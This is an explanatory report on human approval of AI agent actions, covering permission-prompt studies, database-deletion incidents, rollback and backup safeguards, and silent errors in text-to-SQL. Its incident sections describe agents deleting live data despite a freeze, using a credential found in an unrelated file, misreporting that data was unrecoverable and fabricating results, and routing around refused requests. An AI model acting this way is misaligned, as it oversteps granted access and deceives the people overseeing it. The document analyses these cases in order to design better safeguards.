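Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the US who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some evening tidying up. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach:

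- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- reading private messages

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They took 142 seconds on average to answer all 18 prompts, or about eight seconds per prompt.

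A second group, of 44 people, had help from a model that allowed eight actions by itself and passed the ten doubtful ones to the user. All eight actions it allowed were required, and all seven cases of overreach were among the ten it passed on. Even so, this group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. With samples this small, the 5.7-point gap between the groups could easily be chance, but there is no sign that removing the easy prompts made people stricter about the rest.

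The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked 39.6% of the overreach. After adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model-assisted design, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

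The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent 199 overreach actions back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of these. "Allow" rules let another 15 through, and "never" rules stopped 31. Every private-data action in the day was overreach, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

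The rule-writers approved a larger share of prompts than the other groups for each of the seven actions, and Yan's data can't show why. One cause may be that the wariest people wrote "never" rules, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But that can't explain the whole difference, because the 39.6% includes what the "never" rules blocked. Some participants changed their minds. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions that, before the task, they had said an assistant should never take. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

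Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first, then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone to bring its size closer to that of the others. Those later recruits could have differed from the original participants, but an analysis without them gave a similar result. The remaining 16 rule-writers blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). The late recruitment doesn't affect the 59.6% or the 53.9%, because nobody joined those two groups afterwards.

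### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both hold

The two experiments asked people to do quite different things.

| | Coding testers | Simulated day, every action approved |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in a session | More than 50 in some | 18 |
| Bad actions among them | 1 | 7 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain English |
| Kind of bad action | Clearly dangerous | Uninvited, sometimes useful |
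| What the person was there to do | Take part in a coding study | Supervise the assistant |
| Share stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The number of prompts accounts for only part of the gap. Coding testers who met the dangerous command early, before they had much reason to be tired, stopped it only about 17% of the time. In Yan's study, people who answered 10 prompts did no better than people who answered 18.

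Wording probably matters more. Yan's participants read "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", with the tool's technical name hidden behind an icon, while a coding tester had to work out the consequence from the command itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the prompt showed while keeping the task the same. Their 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't show that the file contains raw rows.

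| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

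Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising that information (last row) may have added a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the interval includes zero. With better prompts, people also took about twice as long to answer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. Because the study had only 20 people per version and no preregistered analysis plan, the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

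The rarity of bad actions is another likely cause. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so a participant who had just refused an uninvited purchase had reason to look closely at the next request. The coding testers saw only one dangerous command among a series of routine ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, similarly found that people searching pictures for an object miss a larger share of targets when few pictures contain one.

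However, a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to refuse than overreach, because whether overreach is bad is partly a matter of opinion. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. A clearly dangerous command leaves less room for disagreement, which makes the coding testers' result more striking.

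The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes. A data tool that asks for approval of every statement is more like the coding study, because the prompt shows code, bad statements are rare, and the user is trying to get an answer. If the tool runs reads without asking and requests approval only for writes, users see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them deserve attention. Describing a DELETE as "permanently remove one shipment from order 2" would bring the tool even closer to Yan's conditions.

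Neither experiment tested a statement that is safe to run but answers the wrong question, such as the October query, which would have looked like one of the harmless requests.

### Automation complacency

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft in which designers had automated most of the control and left people to monitor it, a job people do badly. Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even a motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour without losing attention. She also argued that if a machine has the job because it makes better decisions than a person can, even an attentive person has no good way to tell whether those decisions are right. Someone who uses an agent because they can't write SQL has the same problem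 when the tool asks them to approve a query.

Later researchers called the loss of vigilance "automation complacency". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. The finding about competing tasks fits the two catch rates reasonably well, since Yan's participants only had to supervise.

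Complacency differs from approval fatigue, in which people stop reading because there are too many prompts. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each prompt using up some of it. On this view, a tool that prompts reviewers 500 times a day can be less safe than one that prompts them five times, because routine requests leave them with too little attention for the dangerous one. Turan's results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers.

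Asking for approval less often should reduce fatigue, but it may not reduce complacency, which grows when the agent is usually right. As the agent improves, users have less reason to read each statement, so they can catch a smaller share of the bad ones. The total number of bad statements that run may still fall, because the agent produces fewer of them.

In interviews with 12 users of AI tools, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they could describe lapses in their oversight afterwards but might not recognise one while it was happening. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied how 303 people responded to deception through an AI agent and found that susceptibility was widespread. It names a narrow focus on the task as one cause, and recommends warnings that interrupt people and make checking easy.

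### How habits change with experience

Experienced users more often let an agent run without approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

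That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people stop dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people gradually changing a setting they never liked. And people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those for whom the agent has worked well.

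Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it. Where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it, as it often does in data work, the shift may be slower or take another form. A SELECT can also finish before anyone can interrupt it, so an experienced analyst can only read the query beforehand or check the result afterwards.

### How practitioners describe their decisions

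Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, and because people easily miss their own lapses, the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

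About 77% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Several interviewees relax inside a sandbox, which supports the suspicion that Anthropic's test environment made its testers less careful than they would be at work.

Almost all respondents (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. That preference is sensible for protecting data from damage, but it means the October query would get the least scrutiny of anything the agent does, even from people who take permission requests seriously.

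A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that stopping to approve actions defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Deadlines also make people less careful. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since a tool that learned from them could turn a tired user's habit into a standing approval.

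Some prompts also don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31, a prompt had appeared but told the user too little (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack expertise, are tired, or both. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer an automated reviewer as the remedy.

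Refusing an action doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the earlier refusals. Similarly, if the shop's analyst rejects a DELETE on order 2's shipment, a data agent might next propose an UPDATE that moves the shipment to a different order. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools let people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

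## When an unreviewed statement causes damage, and what can be undone

Agents have deleted real databases outside experiments, and some of the people affected have published accounts of what happened. Three of these accounts are detailed enough to judge whether a confirmation prompt would have helped. All three involve coding agents, but a data agent with the same access could cause the same losses. The accounts can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people rarely report sessions in which no data was lost.

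### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. He had asked the agent for a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. He then told the agent to freeze the code. When he returned to the project, the agent had erased the database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

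Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025), which is very close to asking for confirmation. But this rule and the freeze were both written instructions, which the agent could read and still not follow. Replit was still building a chat-only mode at the time, according to Fortune. The agent needed no special credentials because the app and its database were both on Replit.

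The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restores an earlier checkpoint, including the database, and Replit did recover his data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated data and test results.

A confirmation prompt enforced by the software would probably have prevented this. The command would have waited until Lemkin came back, and he would have seen that it was a deletion during a freeze he had ordered.

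### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database's files) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed a token, which works as a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and the live database was gone within nine seconds.

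Crane's complaint that there was "no confirmation step" is about Railway. He doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. The project did have written safety rules, and when Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the ones it had broken. This "confession", which the press emphasized, is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model will generate a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one.

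Accounts of the recovery differ, mainly because Crane wrote his post before the data was restored. The newest backup he could restore then was three months old, and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway restored the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said it took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Crane's company had all its data back.

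The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports a remaining three-month gap, which matches Crane's first post but contradicts Railway's later statement. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. Mallett also says Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib calls Cursor Railway's product, but it belonged to neither company.

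Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account.

A confirmation prompt in Cursor might have stopped the deletion, because the command contained the word `volumeDelete` and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a reader who also assumed the volume belonged to staging could easily have approved it, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

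Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. But an agent can type a name as easily as a person can, so a text message to the owner's phone is a better barrier. The message could also include a note that the volume holds live data.

### A live database used as scratch space, July 2026

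Claude Opus 5 emptied the database behind a developer's personal website on 28 July 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer wrote on Reddit that it happened within ten minutes of trying Claude Code.

According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report from a Russian security news outlet, the developer was reworking some of the site's pages. He connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The owner had therefore chosen to give the agent both auto-execute and full write access.

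The damage came from a command that sounds harmless. The agent was using Prisma, a toolkit that changes a database's structure through files of SQL called migrations. The steps were these:

1. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure.
2. To make such comparisons, Prisma replays the migrations in a disposable "shadow database". The agent gave it the address of the live database for this purpose.
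3. Prisma empties a shadow database before it starts, without asking. It cleared all 22 tables.
4. It then rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of migrations, so two newer tables disappeared altogether.

The site lost its records of users, reviews and likes, nearly 130 tool entries, and the settings for 21 comparison pages. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies.

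A confirmation prompt would probably not have saved this database. The developer would have had to know that Prisma erases its shadow database and notice that the address was the live one. Will Madden writes on Prisma's blog, in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), that since version 6.15 Prisma has refused to run its most destructive commands for any agent it detects until a person consents. But emptying the shadow database is a routine part of planning a migration. In version 8, Prisma addressed the problem by comparing the two structures without a shadow database.

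Other companies' models have done similar damage. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro describes losing every table in a Supabase database while the agent tried to fix an administrator's login.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Switching Replit's agent to a read-only database account could have enforced Lemkin's freeze, regardless of how the agent interpreted his instructions. It would have been less useful to the developer in July, who wanted the agent to make repairs.

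Restricting the agent's database account would not have helped at PocketOS. The agent deleted the storage underneath the database through the hosting company, using a token that nobody had given it, and never sent the database any SQL. The owner therefore also has to remove or restrict any other credentials on the machine.

Supabase recommends connecting agents in read-only mode and limiting them to one project. Willison considers the risk enormous even then, because hostile instructions hidden in the data can still direct an agent that reads private records. Read-only mode prevents the agent from writing those records into the database for an attacker to read, but the agent may have other ways to send them.

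### An UPDATE that changes 40,000 rows

An agent that has to write can do so inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps provisional until someone commits them. Suppose the shop has grown to 40,000 orders and must recall a faulty product. A table called `recalls` lists the 12 affected orders, and the user asks the agent to mark them. The agent writes:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders
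SET status = 'recalled'
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM recalls);
```

BEGIN opens the transaction. The UPDATE runs, and the database reports that it has changed 40,000 rows.

The statement uses the wrong column name, but it looks correct and many reviewers would have approved it. The column in `recalls` is called `order_ref`, not `order_id`, so SQL uses the `order_id` column from `orders` instead. Each order's number is then compared with itself, so every order matches. Prisma 8 can reject an UPDATE that has no WHERE clause, but this one has one.

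The user expected 12 rows and enters one word:

```sql
ROLLBACK;
```

All 40,000 orders return to their previous status. Under the usual settings, other people using the database never saw the change. The agent corrects the column name and runs the statement in a new transaction, and this time the database reports 12 affected rows. The user checks those rows, because the count could be right even if the statement changed the wrong ones, and then enters COMMIT to make the change permanent.

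A user doesn't need to know SQL to see that a statement affected 40,000 rows instead of 12, but someone still has to look. A tool can make the comparison automatically by asking the user for the expected number in advance and rolling back if the result differs. The expected number has to come from the user or a separate source. If the agent gets it by counting rows with the same faulty condition, it will also get 40,000, and the check will pass.

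Manual commit, which DBeaver offers for data changes, protects the data only if the agent can't send COMMIT itself. An open transaction also stops other people from changing the affected rows, so a user who delays the decision may hold up the shop's orders. Some databases, including MySQL and Oracle, commit structural changes automatically, so rollback can't undo a DROP TABLE there, though it can in PostgreSQL.

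### Dry runs and branches

A dry run shows what a statement would do without executing it. For the recall, the agent could run a SELECT that counts the rows matching the WHERE clause, and a count of 40,000 would reveal the mistake before anything changed. Prisma 8 does something similar for structural changes. It labels each operation in a plan, and one of the labels is "destructive". When its `db update` command runs without a person present, it stops at any change that would destroy data and lists the operations responsible. An agent can override this with a flag that covers only the listed operations, whereas older flags accepted any data loss the command might cause.

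The command that emptied the July database was meant for planning, so a preview is safe only if the tool that produces it can't write to live data.

A database branch is a copy that an agent can work on while the live database keeps running. Many services create one in seconds by sharing the unchanged data and storing only the differences. If the July developer had connected the agent to a branch, with no credentials for the live database, Prisma would have emptied the branch and he could have made another. Madden says Prisma is preparing a service that tries a migration on a duplicate of the live database and reports whether it worked. The service can take a backup just before the live run, and the agent never holds the database's credentials.

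PocketOS shows why the credentials matter. Its agent was working in staging, but the token it found also worked on production. Branches also contain the same confidential rows as the original unless somebody removes them, and a change that worked on a branch can still fail on the live data, which may have changed since the branch was created.

### Backups the agent can't delete

Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups with the volume, so the agent's request appeared to remove both. Railway also held disaster backups at another site, which made the recovery possible. Madden mentions another case in which an agent deleted a database on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, which usually means keeping it in a separate account.

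Even a safe backup restores the database only to its state when the backup was made. If the shop backs up at midnight and an agent deletes the orders table at 5 p.m., restoring the backup loses the orders placed since midnight unless the database also keeps a log of changes.

Delayed deletion can prevent that loss if someone notices in time. Railway's dashboard already gave owners 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the older route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route and to the backups. Crane noticed the deletion almost immediately, but a 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday, before many companies' staff are back at work.

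### What no backup restores

A rollback or backup restores the contents of a database, but it doesn't undo what people or other systems have already done with the data.

If the tool had committed the mistaken recall, the shop's email system might have sent 40,000 customers instructions to return their orders. Restoring the table wouldn't unsend the emails. A rollback may not help either, because a database function that calls an outside service can send a message before the transaction ends.

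Reading data can have permanent effects too. If an agent copies customers' addresses into a report and sends it to the wrong company, the disclosure can't be undone, even though the table is unchanged. If a manager has already ordered stock because of the incorrect £250 figure, the shop may have to keep it even after someone corrects the query.

Some harm also happens while the data is missing. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, too late to help those customers.

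### Asking only about what can't be undone

People's attention to prompts is limited, which is a reason to spend it on actions that have no way back. Abdelwahab states Railway's version of the principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. For a data tool, the rule would look roughly like this:

| Action | Way to undo it | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| UPDATE inside an open transaction | Roll back | No |
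| Committing that UPDATE | Restore a backup, possibly losing later orders | Yes |
| DROP TABLE on a branch | Discard the branch | No |
| Deleting a volume with a 48-hour delay | Cancel in time | No, but notify the owner |
| Sending an email to customers | None | Yes |

Under this rule, the tool asks the user to confirm the recall after the UPDATE has run but before it becomes permanent. The user sees the number 40,000 when deciding, which is much more informative than the code alone.

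The rule fails if whoever applies it is wrong about what can be undone, and several of the incidents involved this mistake. Replit's agent said a deletion was permanent when it could be undone. At PocketOS, the agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Tom's Hardware headline *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

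People also misjudge whether an action can be undone, partly because the answer can depend on how the action was carried out. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked for it back on the company's support forum, in a thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026). An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway later recovered PocketOS's volume after the same kind of request.

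Wrongly treating an action as reversible can destroy the database, whereas the opposite mistake usually just leads to an unnecessary prompt. A tool should therefore require confirmation whenever it can't establish that an undo exists. It should rely on facts it can check, such as whether it opened the transaction itself or when the last off-site backup finished, and not on the agent's opinion. Those checks would still miss the stock order, because the tool receives only a SELECT and has no information about what the manager will do with the figure.

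## Why a query that runs without error can return a wrong answer

The agent reported October revenue of £250, but the shop's two orders total £150, so the agent overstated revenue by two-thirds. No error message appeared because the SQL was valid and the database ran it as written. A mistake like this, with a plausible result and no warning, is called a silent error.

The mistake is in the JOIN line, which pairs an order with every one of its shipments. Order 1 went out in two shipments, so it appears twice in the rows that the database adds up:

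| order_id | amount (£) | shipment_id | shipped_on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 | 2026-10-03 |
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 2026-10-17 |
| 2 | 50 | 13 | 2026-10-21 |

A correct query uses the shipments only to decide which orders to include:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN (
  SELECT order_id
  FROM shipments
  WHERE shipped_on BETWEEN '2026-10-01' AND '2026-10-31'
);
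```

This counts each order once, however many shipments it has, and returns 150. Changing the original to `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` is shorter and also returns 150, but only because the two orders have different amounts. `DISTINCT` removes repeated amounts, not repeated orders, so if order 2 had also cost £100, the query would return 100 instead of 200.

With two orders, anyone who knows the shop would notice the extra £100. In a larger business where one order in thirty ships in two parts, the total would be about 3% too high, and few people would question it.

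### Other common silent errors

People who write SQL for a living make these mistakes too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited queries that people had written as reference answers for testing AI systems. Several of the mistakes it describes have close equivalents in the shop's database.

**Dates.** Suppose the orders table also has an `ordered_on` column. An agent that filters on it instead of `shipped_on` will leave out an order placed in September and shipped in October. Even with `shipped_on`, the October query would lose almost a full day of shipments if the column stored times as well as dates, because it would stop at midnight at the start of 31 October. Jin and Zhu found this cut-off in four of the model answers.

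A query can return a wrong answer because it lacks a filter. An orders table, for example, may include cancelled or test orders that nobody thinks to mention in a question. In one database from the audit, a table of Californian schools also contained school districts, and only the `rtype` column distinguished the two. The database's documentation described that column as not useful, so the model answers about schools did not filter on it.

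**Business terms.** "Revenue" could include or exclude refunds and delivery charges, as well as tax. A medical database in the audit had a Diagnosis column in each of two tables, and a question about the "doctor's diagnosis" could have meant either. Some terms have a definite meaning that the query writer doesn't know. In Formula One results, "+1 Lap" marks a driver who finished a lap behind the leader, but the model answers didn't count these drivers as finishers.

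**Missing values.** Databases mark a missing value as NULL, and a comparison with NULL is neither true nor false. The condition `status <> 'cancelled'` therefore drops every order whose status is missing, along with the cancelled ones. Averages also skip missing values, so if three of ten customers left no rating, the database divides the total by seven.

### How benchmarks measure accuracy

Researchers test text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions into queries, on benchmarks that supply databases, questions and a reference query for each question. The scoring program runs the system's query and the reference query on the same database, and counts the answer as correct if the results match. The share of matches is called execution accuracy. On the October question, a system that returned 250 would be marked wrong against a reference result of 150.

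A wrong query can also match the reference result by coincidence. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to find a customer's average spending on book orders. The reference query adds up the items in each order and then averages the orders. A wrong query averaged the prices of individual items, and passed because each of that customer's orders had only one item. The faulty October query would also pass on a test database where no order had shipped in two parts.

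In a pilot by Zhu and colleagues, 32.8% of the queries that matched the reference result were not logically equivalent to the reference query. Some of those differences might never show up in real data, so some of these queries may still return correct answers in practice. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating extra test databases with duplicates and empty values, which make non-equivalent queries more likely to return different results.

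Scoring programs also differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results, according to *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026). A request for "a list of customers" could reasonably return names, ID numbers or both, yet most programs accept only one version.

### Scores in 2026

The two best-known benchmarks are BIRD, which uses large databases with messy values, and Spider 2.0, which uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. Scores on both have risen quickly. When the *Spider 2.0* paper came out, its agent solved 21.3% of the tasks. By the end of May 2026, the top entry on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard scored 90.3% on the version that runs on Snowflake. Zhu and colleagues report that the best BIRD leaderboard score rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026.

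| Benchmark | System | Date | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Google's Gemini-SQL2 | June 2026 | 80.0% |
| BIRD | Best leaderboard entry | August 2026 | 82% |
| BIRD, with corrected reference queries | ReViSQL-K2.6 | August 2026 | 93.0% |
| BIRD training databases, 796 questions | Agent running Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 77.3% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Native mini | May 2026 | 90.3% |
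| ESQ-Bench, three tiers | GPT-4o | August 2026 | 79.8%, 60.3%, 57.2% |

The Gemini figure comes from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, and the Claude figure comes from *LuthorSQL* (2026). The rows are based on different questions, so they are not a ranking of the systems.

Zhu and colleagues trained ReViSQL-K2.6 on questions and queries that experts had corrected. It scored 92.97%, the first score above the human baseline of 92.96%. The comparison is approximate because the people in the baseline answered a different set of BIRD questions.

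Companies' own databases can be harder. The last row of the table comes from *ESQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business databases that run on Oracle. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would presumably do better. *GROUND* (2026) describes two other benchmarks, BEAVER and EntSQL, which are built around private company data and internal reporting rules. It notes that models that excel on public benchmarks perform poorly on BEAVER.

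*Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) reports a practitioner's test on 107 real business questions. An agent that had only the table definitions answered 32% correctly. When asked how much of the sales pipeline a conference had influenced, it confidently gave a figure 4.4 times too high. This is one team's test of its own data, but the low score is consistent with a broader problem, which is that table definitions don't include a company's rules for counting.

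Buyers often have no accuracy figure for the product they are considering. Kerner (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI launched its Data agent in September 2026 without a published benchmark, in the same week that Databricks released one.

### Wrong reference answers

Execution accuracy is measured against a reference query that is assumed to be correct. Jin and Zhu checked that assumption with an AI reviewer that ran test queries and reported suspected errors, which human SQL experts then confirmed or rejected. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a widely used subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). Some errors were in the question or the accompanying notes, but the most common kind in both benchmarks came from misunderstanding the data or the database's structure. The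 Spider team updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and Zhu audited, so the 62.8% may not apply to the 2026 leaderboard.

To measure the effect on scores, they took 100 random BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 systems on both versions. The systems' scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to joint first, while two other systems dropped nine places. The ranking on the original 100 examples correlated strongly with the ranking on BIRD's full development set (0.85) but only weakly with the ranking on the corrected examples (0.32).

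CHESS's answers to 12 questions went from being marked wrong to being marked right when only the reference query changed. In five of these, the person who wrote the reference query had left out DISTINCT when counting, so the query could count the same item more than once, much like the October query. CHESS had avoided this mistake and was marked wrong for it. Another system had made the same mistake on two questions and lost its marks for them after the correction.

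In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google (2026) found that over two-thirds of a text-to-SQL system's apparent failures came from flawed reference answers. A leaderboard score therefore doesn't directly show a system's true error rate. If the same proportion held for a system that scored 80%, its real accuracy would be about 93%, minus whatever it had gained from wrong queries whose results happened to match the reference.

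The same faults affect training. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, had experts check 2,500 BIRD training examples and found that 52% of the reference queries needed correction. A model rewarded for matching a wrong reference query learns to repeat the mistake. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised one model's accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points.

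### Declining to answer

A system that sometimes makes silent errors could give each query a confidence score and withhold the answer if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose the shop's staff ask an agent 100 questions, and someone later checks every answer:

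| Confidence score | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 70–89% | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 50–69% | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Below 50% | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The shop can now compare thresholds:

| Minimum score | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 14 | 15.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 70% | 7 | 10% | 17 |
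| 90% | 40% | 2 | 5% | 42 |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% prevents five wrong answers but also withholds 25 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the staff do with the figures. The system can also pass a doubtful question on instead of refusing it. In *LuthorSQL*, a small model on the company's own hardware answers when its confidence is high and otherwise calls a slower, more expensive agent.

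A score threshold helps only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. If the shop's agent assigned its scores at random, about 20% of its answers would be wrong at every threshold, and raising the threshold would only reduce the number of answers.

### What predicts a correct query

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared several ways to produce such a score. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and Richardson scored the version it produced most often, which was correct for only 45.1% of the questions. The table below gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

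| Basis for the score | Result |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| The same query recurs among the eight attempts | 0.675 |
| The model's own probability for the query | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o judges the query | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 0.776 |
| Both judges combined | 0.822 |

The first row means that a query's running without error was no evidence at all that its answer was right.

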